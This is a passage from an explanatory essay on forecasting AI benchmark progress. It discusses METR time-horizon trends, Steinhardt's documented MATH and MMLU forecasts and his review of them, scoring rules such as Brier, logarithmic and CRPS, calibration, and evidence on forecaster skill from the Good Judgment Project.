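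The starting value is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend by a year gives anywhere from 10 hours, using the low end and the slowest doubling time, to 211 hours, using the high end and the fastest.

Changing the tasks also changed the slope. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the new one, with mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates.

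Each horizon is estimated from a fitted curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. METR also tried replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This should only have helped the model, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because with fewer failures on easy tasks the fitted curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% sooner. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method, one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

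A longer window gives more data points and a steadier slope than a shorter one, but it includes years when progress may have had a different pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, notes that METR first suggested a faster trend since 2024 on the basis of only six data points. A chart by Poleg with METR's results up to April 2026 still shows a difference, with doubling times of about 188 days for the full period and 129 days since 2023.

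Some evidence favours using recent data. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 fixed models on questions from different years and predicted each model's accuracy on the following year's questions. Using only the latest year's accuracy cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. This is a reason to try a short window on record scores, but it doesn't prove that a short window will do better there. Records change because new models arrive, while in this study the models stayed the same and the questions changed.

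An analyst can compare windows by testing how well each would have forecast past scores, and should publish the forecasts from all of them if the test doesn't show which is best. For METR's series, later measurements may not show which forecast was right either, because all three forecasts in the table exceed 16 hours, the level above which METR calls its measurements unreliable with the current tasks.

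### Strengths and failures

Extrapolation takes little time. The MATH forecast takes a few minutes with a calculator, and a computer can run Ho and colleagues' fit to 1,324 scores in several seconds. Outsiders can also check the work, because METR and Ho's team both publish their code.

The biggest advantage of a rule is that an analyst can test it on past scores. The analyst applies it to only the scores from before a chosen date, then compares the forecast with what followed. People can't do the same for a year they have lived through, because they already know roughly what happened. Such tests still overstate the method's accuracy if the analyst tries many versions and reports the best one. Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions, so some of the best one's lead may be luck.

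One sign that a series is too short is that removing a single score changes the forecast a lot. For MMLU, the least-squares forecast of 82% rises to 85% without the December 2021 score and falls to 77% without the March 2022 one. Anyone who receives a trend forecast can ask for this check.

Near a benchmark's ceiling, each new record adds less than the one before, and systems from different developers score within a few points of each other. A real slowdown in AI progress would look the same on that one benchmark. Analysts can tell the two apart by checking whether the same systems are still improving on harder tests, in which case the ceiling explains the smaller gains. Saturation looks different on METR's tasks because the time horizon has no maximum. As models approach the longest tasks, reasonable changes in the analysis shift the estimates more. METR found that leaving out the publicly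 available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7, while most models' estimates moved by only 5 to 10%.

When the pace of progress changes, new scores keep landing on the same side of the trend line. Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Every model that set a new high after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Using the whole series, they date the change to April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year.

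The difference is large enough to make a forecast badly wrong. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, has a capability of 1.67. At the old growth rate, the best model would have reached about 2.2 by August 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, has a capability of 2.65.

The date of the change is uncertain. The growth rate rose by a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of 2 that Ho and colleagues had required to count a speed-up as detected. When they ran their procedure on simulated data without any speed-up, it falsely reported one 38% of the time on average. In simulations where the pace did double and noise was moderate, the procedure needed two to three months of new data to detect the change. An analyst who switches to a new slope as soon as a few scores beat the line will therefore sometimes be reacting to noise, but waiting for certainty means continuing to publish forecasts that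 are too low if the speed-up is real.

A change in what drives progress doesn't show up in benchmark scores until it has taken effect. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Ho and colleagues mention a possible slowdown in compute growth and a possible speed-up if AI systems take over more of AI research. Past scores are compatible with all of these arguments, so an analyst who finds one convincing has to change the slope by hand, as Steinhardt did for MATH, and should publish the forecast with and without the change.

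## Making a benchmark forecast by judgment

An analyst who adjusts a trend line's slope by hand is forecasting partly by judgment. When a client pays people to make the whole forecast, the forecasters also decide how much weight to give the trend. Clients have several good reasons to do this, and each has its own risk.

### Reasons to pay people

When a benchmark has too few scores to fit a trend line, as MATH did, a forecaster can still draw on what has happened to other benchmarks. One reader of Steinhardt's first review of the contest brought up LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage. The best score on it rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Someone who had thought of LAMBADA in 2021 might have given MATH a real chance of a similar jump, though the reader thought of it only after MATH scores had jumped.

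A short series makes judgment harder too. *Forecasters what do they know* says judgmental methods work best with quick feedback, plenty of past data or good comparable cases, and continuous trends. A new benchmark offers little of this, so forecasters may fall back on habit. Sempere worries in particular about the habit of predicting no change. If a disaster has a 2% chance each year, people who put the chance near zero will usually have the better track record for decades, until it happens. On MATH, predicting no change would have worked for almost sixteen months.

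Another reason is that much of the useful evidence never appears in the scores. People can read papers before anyone builds on them, follow what companies are working on and study the question's rules. Developers' focus seems to matter a lot. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training. A fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. That may explain the difference, but the series also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a speed-up hard to detect.

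A forecaster can use a plausible story about companies' effort to decide which way to adjust a forecast, but not how far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes two such stories from the AI Digest survey. Many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, so as not to draw attention to their models' hacking ability. The median forecast was 62%, and the record reached 82%. Some argued that progress on SWE-bench Verified would be fast because companies work hard to raise that score. The median forecast was 88%, but the record reached only 80.9%. Epoch AI considers the second argument broadly right and the shortfall slightly puzzling. One possible explanation is that the faulty problems OpenAI found in its February 2026 audit would put the ceiling near 84%, but no respondent could have read that audit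 in January 2025.

Some clients need a full probability distribution with reasons they can check. The error formula for a straight line gives a range that extends equally far above and below the trend, but a person can give a 12% chance to almost no progress, spread the rest over large gains, and explain why. In Sempere's experience, studying a topic in depth and writing a report that includes predictions is often more meaningful than giving predictions alone, but forecasters don't do this often.

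Most people will give only a number unless the client insists on a range or reasons. In the AI Digest survey, 380 people answered the RE-Bench question, but only 149 gave a valid 80% range. On a question about AI companies' annualized revenue, 317 people answered and 33 gave reasons. Epoch AI found that 22 of the 33 explanations were too vague to show which measure of revenue the writer meant. Some people wrote that they were extrapolating previous trends but didn't say which ones.

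One person can answer many different questions, while a trend line needs separate data for each. The Berkeley contest covered competition mathematics, exam questions, recognising actions in videos, and classifying images altered to fool the system. It also included questions about how much computing power various countries and organisations would use. But people who answer many questions have less time for each. Sempere observes that forecasters usually do fairly little research before they predict, partly because platforms pay them badly or not at all. By the last question of the AI Digest survey, which was about an opinion poll, the number of respondents had fallen to 317, and Epoch AI suspects that many of them simply picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

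### Steinhardt's forecast for MATH

Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast shows the whole process because he published his reasoning with the numbers and reviewed both a year later. The task was to predict the highest MATH score by 30 June 2023. The record at the time of the forecast was 50.3%. His research group spent a one-hour meeting on this question and the one about MMLU, listing what might matter, looking up facts, making first forecasts, then discussing and revising them. Steinhardt was also the judge for doubtful cases on MATH, which he called "a bit sketchy", but he expected the answer to be clear.

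The group first asked why Minerva had done so well and which of its methods could still improve. Google had built Minerva by further training its language model PaLM on mathematical and scientific text. The largest version had 540 billion parameters, and a smaller one had 62 billion.

| Possible improvement | Evidence in July 2022 | Estimated gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among many answers than taking the most common one | In 256 attempts, the smaller Minerva found a correct, properly reasoned answer to at least 68% of problems, 25 points more than it got by majority vote | 8 is easy to imagine, up to 25 |
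| More training on mathematics | Minerva had not yet gone once through all its mathematical text | About 5 |
| A better-trained starting model | PaLM had seen too little text for its size | About 4, but expensive |
| Better prompts for step-by-step reasoning | Such prompts had raised PaLM's scores on other tests by about 5 to 40 points | 3 to 5, up to 10 |
| A larger model | The larger Minerva scored 7 points higher than the smaller one | About 2 |

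The modest estimates add up to about 22 points. Steinhardt assumed for the moment that Google or another large organisation would try to raise the score, and put the median gain at 21 points. His 25th percentile was 14 points, in case some of the improvements didn't happen, and his 80th percentile was 28. Added to 50.3%, these gains give a median score of about 71%, a 25th percentile of about 64% and an 80th percentile of about 78%.

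The group also looked at the problems Minerva got wrong and estimated that calculation mistakes caused about 30% of the errors, so fixing them would add around 15 points. Steinhardt thought they would probably be fairly easy to fix. He mentioned calculators as one possible aid, although the MATH team had ruled them out a few months earlier in the comment under Barnett's question.

Next came the trend. Steinhardt's 2.9 points a month led to 85%, but he did not expect this pace to last. On many earlier datasets, the scores had jumped soon after release and then risen more slowly, and on some the slowdown was huge. MATH still seemed to have plenty of easy improvements left, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace. That gives

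50.3 + 0.6 × 2.9 × 12 ≈ 71%

which matches the estimate from the list. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people made both estimates in the same hour. A guess of 50% would have given 68%, and 80% would have given 78%.

Both estimates assumed that somebody would make progress, so Steinhardt also estimated the chance that nobody would. He counted six papers since the start of 2019 that had introduced a language model with leading results across many tests, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at a steady rate, the chance of none in a given year is

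e^(−1.7) ≈ 18%

Steinhardt guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for large-scale papers on mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of getting neither would be 6%. He doubled this to 12% because a slow year for one kind would probably be slow for the other, and because the developers of a new language model might not test it on MATH or use all of Minerva's methods.

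Steinhardt then combined the estimates by intuition and chose a median of 71%. If the 12% covers scores between 50% and 55%, and the other 88% follows the gains he expected if somebody tried, interpolating between his percentiles gives a median of about 69%. He had noted that he should perhaps aim higher because he had underestimated progress before. His first distribution had a 12th percentile of 55%, an 80th of 80% and a 90th of 89%. Even in a forecast this well documented, the reader can't tell how much weight he gave each consideration.

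He waited until this point to adjust towards the Metaculus crowd, whose median was 74% and whose 75th percentile was 83%. He raised his median to 73%, his 80th percentile to 84% and his 90th to 90%. The bottom of his distribution barely moved, and its 10th percentile was now 55%.

### The MMLU forecast

For MMLU, the group relied more on the trend because there were more scores and progress had been steadier. Steinhardt estimated the past pace at 1.2 points a month and expected progress to continue at 75% of that pace, or 10.8 points in a year. Adding this to the record of 67.5% gives a forecast of about 78%.

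But he noticed that existing methods could already beat the record. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that held it, scored 54.9% on MMLU's 19 scientific and technical subjects, while Minerva scored 75.0% on them. These subjects make up a third of the benchmark, so a system that matched the better model in every subject would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that someone would combine the strengths of the two models. Starting from 74.2%, the slowed trend leads to 85%, while the other improvements he could think of would add about 5 points and lead to 79%. He settled on 83%, then lowered it to 82% to allow for an 18% chance that no leading language model would appear. The Metaculus forecast was similar, so he left his own unchanged.

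### How the forecasts turned out

The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions. On MATH, he had moved his median towards the crowd, from 1.4 to 3.4 points above the result, though one case can't show whether such adjustments help in general. On MMLU, starting from 74.2% instead of the official record made the slowed trend about seven points more accurate.

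A forecast can be close for the wrong reasons, so Steinhardt also checked his reasoning in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. The MATH record came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) by Lightman and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 extra training on mathematics. Steinhardt's best guess at the sources of the gain was:

- 8 points from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions
- 5 points from a larger model
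- 4 points from a better balance between the model's size and the amount of text it learned from
- 2 points from more training data overall
- minus 1 point from less training on mathematics specifically.

These add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3.

The biggest item came from a step that Lightman and colleagues took only to get solutions in a consistent format. They had the model write out solutions to the training problems, kept the ones with correct answers and trained it on those. Steinhardt points to earlier work in which a similar technique raised the score on an easier mathematics test from 74% to 82%. His 2022 list included better step-by-step reasoning, with a gain of up to 10 points, but he had probably been thinking of better prompts for a finished model rather than extra training.

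In 2022 he had estimated the gain from model size as if the amount of training data would stay the same, forgetting that developers usually train larger models on more data. He had also overlooked that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. For example, the new record-holder got 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

The first item on Steinhardt's list, a better way to choose among answers than a majority vote, contributed nothing to the official record. Lightman and colleagues found such a method, and it added about 10 points, but they had trained it on data that the contest rules prohibited. With those points, the record would have been close to 80%, or roughly the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. He therefore predicted what researchers would try better than the official result suggests, but he did not account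 for the rules excluding some of it.

On MMLU, Steinhardt expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models. GPT-4 set the record this way, with no special training for the benchmark. He thinks he slightly underestimated how much a larger model would help. He also mentioned better step-by-step prompts and systems that look up facts, but the record-setting result used neither. Several known techniques would probably have raised GPT-4's score, but nobody had formally documented them on MMLU. A forecast of the record has to allow for this, because an improvement counts only if someone tests it and reports the score.

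Steinhardt judged his reasoning good for both benchmarks, though not great for MATH. This judgment depends partly on his own guesses, because nobody ran the experiments that would separate the effects of size, data and training method. His review also reused his 2022 estimate that a better-trained model would add 4 points, so it doesn't confirm that estimate.

### Errors to look for in a rationale

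A client can check forecasters' written reasons for common mistakes before the result is known. One such mistake is anchoring, which means starting from an available number and adjusting too little. The 2021 forecast of 12.7% on MATH, made when the record was 6.9%, may be an example. A participant who commented on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* recalled that Hypermind plotted the current values, and suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed participants.

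The effect can also push a forecast up. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the starting score in the AI Digest survey from 2% to 24%. The median forecast then went from around 30% below the eventual result to around 10% above it. Forecasters were right to treat the announcement as evidence, but Epoch AI thinks they slightly overreacted. An anchored rationale typically gives the current score and the forecast without explaining the size of the gain. Steinhardt's rationale also started from the current score, but it explained where the next 21 points might come from.

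Another mistake is to assume that problems that are hard for people must be far beyond machines. When the Berkeley group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was too far out of reach for existing models, and Steinhardt had worried about the same thing. Similarly, some respondents to the AI Digest survey explained their Cybench forecasts by saying how hard the benchmark was, without extrapolating its past scores. Epoch AI couldn't see how they had converted that difficulty into a numerical forecast.

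Judging problems by how hard they are for people can also make a forecast too high. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had expected the FrontierMath record to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, and thought even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could do most of the graduate-level work might score close to 75%. The record was 40.7%. The levels did not separate the problems AI systems could solve from those they couldn't, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. Any rationale deserves suspicion if it describes the problems at length but includes little about which ones systems already solve and how fast that is changing.

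Forecasters also tend to dismiss small gains near the bottom of the scale. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that in his own forecasts he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. On the logit scale, the three rises are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20.

Suppose the record score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in three months. If progress follows a straight line, the record will reach 50% almost six years later, but if it follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, it will get there in about thirteen months. A forecaster who measures such early progress only in points is assuming a straight line, even if unintentionally. But on a test of 300 problems, 2% is six correct answers and 4% is twelve, and the difference could easily be luck. A careful forecaster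 would check whether other new systems had also improved before relying on the steeper curve.

Forecasters also often give too little probability to extreme outcomes. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the FrontierMath record would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025. He forecast 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026, and that record had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both results were outside the ranges he had given. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. The midpoint may be a sensible median, but if the two paces are about equally likely, the range has to include the results that each would produce.

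Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a similar forecast, made on 14 January 2026, of the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecaster, who now works at METR, saw signs that recent growth might be faster, but raised the median by only a little over four hours, to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In data METR published later that month, the trend since 2023 gives 37 hours by late 2026, and the trend since 2024 gives 93 hours.

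In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Even at the slowest of METR's doubling times, ten more months of progress would raise it to about 35 hours, close to the top of the January range. At the doubling time since 2023, it would reach 60 hours. Planned Obsolescence now gives a guess of over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, which was another reason for a wide forecast.

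Sometimes a forecast's tails are too thin because of the entry form. Eli Lifland complained in his notes on the 2021 contest that Hypermind's form limited how wide his MMLU distribution could be. When the form isn't the cause, a client can look for thin tails by checking whether the rationale gives separate reasons for the low and high ends of the range. Steinhardt, for example, based his low end on the chance that nobody would publish a relevant paper. His first 90th percentile of 89% was a few points above where the full trend would have led, so it allowed for progress not slowing down at all.

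## What counts as a good track record

A forecaster can give sensible reasons and still be wrong most of the time, so a client also needs to check how earlier forecasts turned out. The client can do this only if the forecaster gave probabilities and deadlines. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a prediction that something "might happen" can mean a chance as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on the context. Forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed also tend to argue that the event almost happened or will happen eventually.

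### Scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that some model will pass 80% on a benchmark by December. The forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if one does and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if none does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

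Some researchers add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) does this, so its scores run from 0 to 2. Anyone comparing two candidates should check that their scores use the same scale.

The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the forecast of 90%, it is 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. It differs from the Brier score mostly in how heavily it penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong forecast. If the event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 90% to 99.9% increases the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.998, but triples the logarithmic score to 6.9. A wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite penalty.

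Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line to show. If the event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, and it is smallest when p equals q.

Benchmark questions usually have numerical answers, which need a different score. The most common is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

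CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the answer being x or lower. H(x) is 1 if the answer turned out to be x or lower, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will the answer be x or lower?" over every value of x.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a record of 60%, a 50% chance to 70% and a 25% chance to 80%, and the record turns out to be 80%. For each value between 60% and 70%, the forecaster gave a 25% chance that the record would be no higher, which adds 0.25² × 10 = 0.625 to the score. Between 70% and 80%, that chance was 75%, which adds 0.75² × 10 = 5.625, for a total of 6.25 points. A forecaster who was certain of 70% would score 10, because the CRPS of a single number is the size of the miss. If the record had been 70% instead, the cautious forecaster would have scored 1.25 and the certain one 0.

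### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Someone who knows that half of all events on a list will happen can say 50% to each of them and be perfectly calibrated without telling the client anything. The ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones is a separate skill, called resolution. Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into

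Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Variability depends only on how often the events happen, so it reflects the questions and not the forecaster.

The table compares three forecasters on 100 questions, 50 of which resolve yes. Ana says 50% every time. Ben and Carla both sort the questions into a likely half, where 40 of 50 events happen, and an unlikely half, where 10 of 50 do. Ben gives these halves the right probabilities, 80% and 20%, while Carla is overconfident.

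| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

Carla is worse calibrated than Ana but much more useful. A client who knows her record can read each 95% as 80% and get Ben's accuracy, but no adjustment would improve Ana's forecasts. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, the best forecasters led largely because of their resolution, though they were better calibrated too.

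In the same data, participants were overconfident at every level of confidence, most of all when they said 100%. When they said 100% in the first fifth of a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time.

Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated person gives each of twenty events an 80% chance, usually between 13 and 19 of them will happen, or 65% to 95%. A calibration chart based on a few dozen forecasts is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a candidate is.

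### Comparing people who answered different questions

Raw scores depend on how hard the questions were. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, even a forecaster who knows this has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If it has a 5% chance, the expected score falls to about 0.05. A candidate can therefore get a good average by answering questions whose outcomes are nearly certain.

Beating a score of 0.25 isn't much of an achievement either. In a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no. Someone who forecast 20% for every question would have scored 0.16, the same as Ben, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

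What counts as a good score also depends on the subject being forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares the best human forecasts with a guess of 50% on every question. The forecasts improve the Brier score by 0.04 on sports and by 0.13 on Metaculus questions, which are mostly geopolitical. Sports leagues design their rules to keep games close, so the larger improvement doesn't mean the Metaculus forecasters are three times as good.

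The usual solution is to compare each forecaster with other people on the same question. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, standardized scores within each question by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Metaculus uses a peer score, which is zero for average accuracy and higher for better accuracy. Suppose one candidate averages 0.05 on questions where everyone else averages 0.04, and another averages 0.20 where everyone else averages 0.25. The first has the better (lower) raw score, but only the second was more accurate than the other forecasters on the same questions.

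The forecasts also have to come from the same date. In the first year of the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, the average score of untrained people working alone improved from 0.44 in a question's first week to 0.31 in its last, on the doubled scale. Someone who joined every question late would look more skilled than people who forecast early. Metaculus avoids this with a version of the peer score that compares everyone's forecasts at a single moment.

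The pooled forecast of all Metaculus users has an average peer score of 12.9, which Metaculus considers very good against its own users. Because peer scores are relative, the same score would mean less against weaker forecasters, so a client should ask who else took part.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time. One forecaster always says 80% and another always says 70%. When the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.09, so the better forecaster gains 0.05. When it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.49, and the better forecaster loses 0.15. The average lead per question is

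0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01

The lead on a single question varies much more than that. Its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.08/√n, so for the expected lead to equal two standard errors,

n = (2 × 0.08 / 0.01)² = 256

After only 25 questions, the worse forecaster would be ahead 22% of the time.

More generally, if one forecaster always gives the true chance q and the other is off by d, the number of questions needed is 16q(1 − q)/d². Halving the gap to five percentage points quadruples that number to 1,024. But if the worse forecaster says 50% when the true chance is 80%, about 29 questions are enough. So you can identify a bad forecaster from a short record, but you need a much longer one to tell which of two good forecasters is better.

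Track records on AI benchmarks are nearly always short. The Berkeley contest had four benchmarks and four deadlines, so it produced only 16 results. Numerical questions help somewhat, because a forecast distribution gives more information than a single probability, but 16 results are still less informative than hundreds would be.

These calculations also assume that the questions are independent, which AI questions often aren't. GPT-4, for example, was behind the June 2023 records on both MMLU and MATH, so anyone who had expected a strong new language model that year got credit twice for one insight. If the leads on every pair of questions have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

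n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 256 questions are worth fewer than ten, and no number of additional questions would bring the total above ten.

A forecaster's general outlook can produce this kind of correlation. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest survey as tracking something like a worldview in which AI systems automate AI research and their abilities surge. People with this view will probably forecast high on most benchmarks, so one fast year would make them look right many times over. Metaculus gives some tournament questions less weight when their answers are likely to be related. A client can do something similar with a candidate's record by counting separate developments instead of questions.

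Luck is a bigger problem when the client picks a winner from a large field. A forecaster with no real advantage has about a 2% chance of beating the average by at least two standard errors. If all 421 people in the AI Digest survey had been equally skilled, about ten would still have done so. Short records make this worse, because people who answer few questions can get very high averages by luck. Metaculus therefore ranks tournament entrants by their total score, which rewards answering more questions.

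The remedy is to select people on one set of questions and judge them on another. When Metaculus compared a team of forecasting programs with professional forecasters, it picked the ten programs that did best on 255 questions and scored them as a team on 93 others. A client can do the same by judging a candidate only on forecasts made after winning the contest that made them known.

Candidates also choose which results to publish. Samotsvety, a forecasting group to which Sempere belongs, has one of the best published records in the field. Astral Codex Ten calls the page presenting it "something of an advertisement", since the group reports real numbers but has some freedom to choose which ones. On the blog's rough scale, professional superforecasters score 35, and the numbers on Samotsvety's page imply a score of 50. One reviewer of the article thought 40 was more realistic in messier conditions,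 which would cut the group's lead from 15 points to 5.

### The Good Judgment Project

Most of the evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from one tournament, run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The first two years had 199 questions, which stayed open for about three and a half months on average. The project paid volunteers a flat fee regardless of accuracy and published rankings to motivate them.

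According to Mellers and colleagues, the project randomly assigned first-year participants to twelve conditions, which combined three levels of training (none, scenario and probability) with four ways of working, including alone and in a team. At the end of the year, the project picked the five best people from each condition, called these 60 the top 2%, and named them superforecasters. It put them in five elite teams of twelve for the second year.

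The superforecasters then beat every other group. In a question's first week, their average Brier score was 0.25 on the doubled scale, compared with 0.38 to 0.46 for the other groups. In the last week, it was 0.07, compared with 0.16 to 0.26.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters kept up their accuracy for two years in a row. If luck had put them at the top in the first year, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second, an effect called regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues found no evidence of this.

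But their working conditions had also changed. The superforecasters now had excellent teammates, and they made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 on regular teams. Some of them may have been lucky in the first year and then become better forecasters in the second, which would hide the regression.

The 2015 analysis by Mellers and colleagues avoids this problem because it leaves out the elite teams. It covers 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. After 25 questions had closed, of which people had answered 15 on average, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The groups could be told apart with fewer than the 256 questions needed to separate two similar forecasters because they came from opposite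 ends of the range, and averaging over 100 people cancels out much of the individual luck.

Some of that gap may not reflect personal skill. People in teams were more accurate than people working alone, and those the project put in teams stayed in one for the second year, so an early lead that came from having teammates would also have lasted. A later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, disputes the project's conclusions about how much teams and training helped, but not its finding that skill persists.

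*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives two further figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. The correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If performance were all luck, only about 2% would have. But a correlation of 0.65 means that someone who is two standard deviations better than average this year should be only about 1.3 standard deviations better next year. The superforecasters' average could still have stayed steady if the benefits of the elite teams made up for the regression of their less skilled members.

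The correlation of 0.65 is useful to a client mainly because it shows that past accuracy is a much better guide for choosing forecasters than intelligence test scores or political knowledge. In the 2015 analysis, each of those had a correlation of only about 0.22 with accuracy. According to Atanasov (2023), the skill of a crowd's members may also matter more to its accuracy than the method for collecting or combining their forecasts.

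The 2% threshold has no special meaning. A commenter in the discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* argues that ability probably doesn't drop sharply there, though the ranking within the top group was more stable than chance would produce. The commenter thinks top forecasters differ most from the rest in how often they update their forecasts. A client who wants a single forecast today of next year's record won't benefit from those updates. The superforecasters' scores from the first week of a question are the best guide to how they would do on such a forecast, and their lead was already large by then.

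### From geopolitics to AI

Almost all of this evidence is about geopolitics, but there are good reasons to expect at least part of the skill to carry over to AI. The Good Judgment Project's questions ranged from nuclear tests to bond ratings, and people who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others. In the 2015 analysis, a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation. The pandemic provided a test in a different field. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that practised non-experts on Metaculus appear to have outperformed experts in infectious-disease modelling on several questions.

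On the other hand, the project's best forecasters were good partly because they knew about politics, which won't help with FrontierMath. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the project also had no statistical models or forecasts for most of its questions, whereas someone forecasting a benchmark often has a list of past scores and has to decide how far to trust the trend. A person can have an excellent geopolitical record without ever having practised this.

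*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that Metaculus forecasts on 152 AI questions were clearly better than chance but worse than the site's average for all questions. Forecasters may be less skilled at AI, or the questions may be harder, and a raw score isn't enough to tell which.

Steinhardt saw the same ambiguity in the Berkeley contest. He has said he wouldn't treat superforecasters as a uniform group. Looking back, he thought the forecasters he got through Hypermind weren't especially good at AI questions, or weren't trying hard enough. He wondered whether the superforecasters at Good Judgment, the other provider he might have used, would have been different. But the pace of progress also surprised some very good AI-focused forecasters he had consulted, so hiring specialists might not have fixed the problem.

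In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere gives another example of how much the choice of group can matter. Samotsvety expects more transformative change from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for a study of existential risk, even though both groups had strong records on short-term questions. Excellent general forecasters can evidently have disagreements about AI that their past scores don't settle.

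### From months to years

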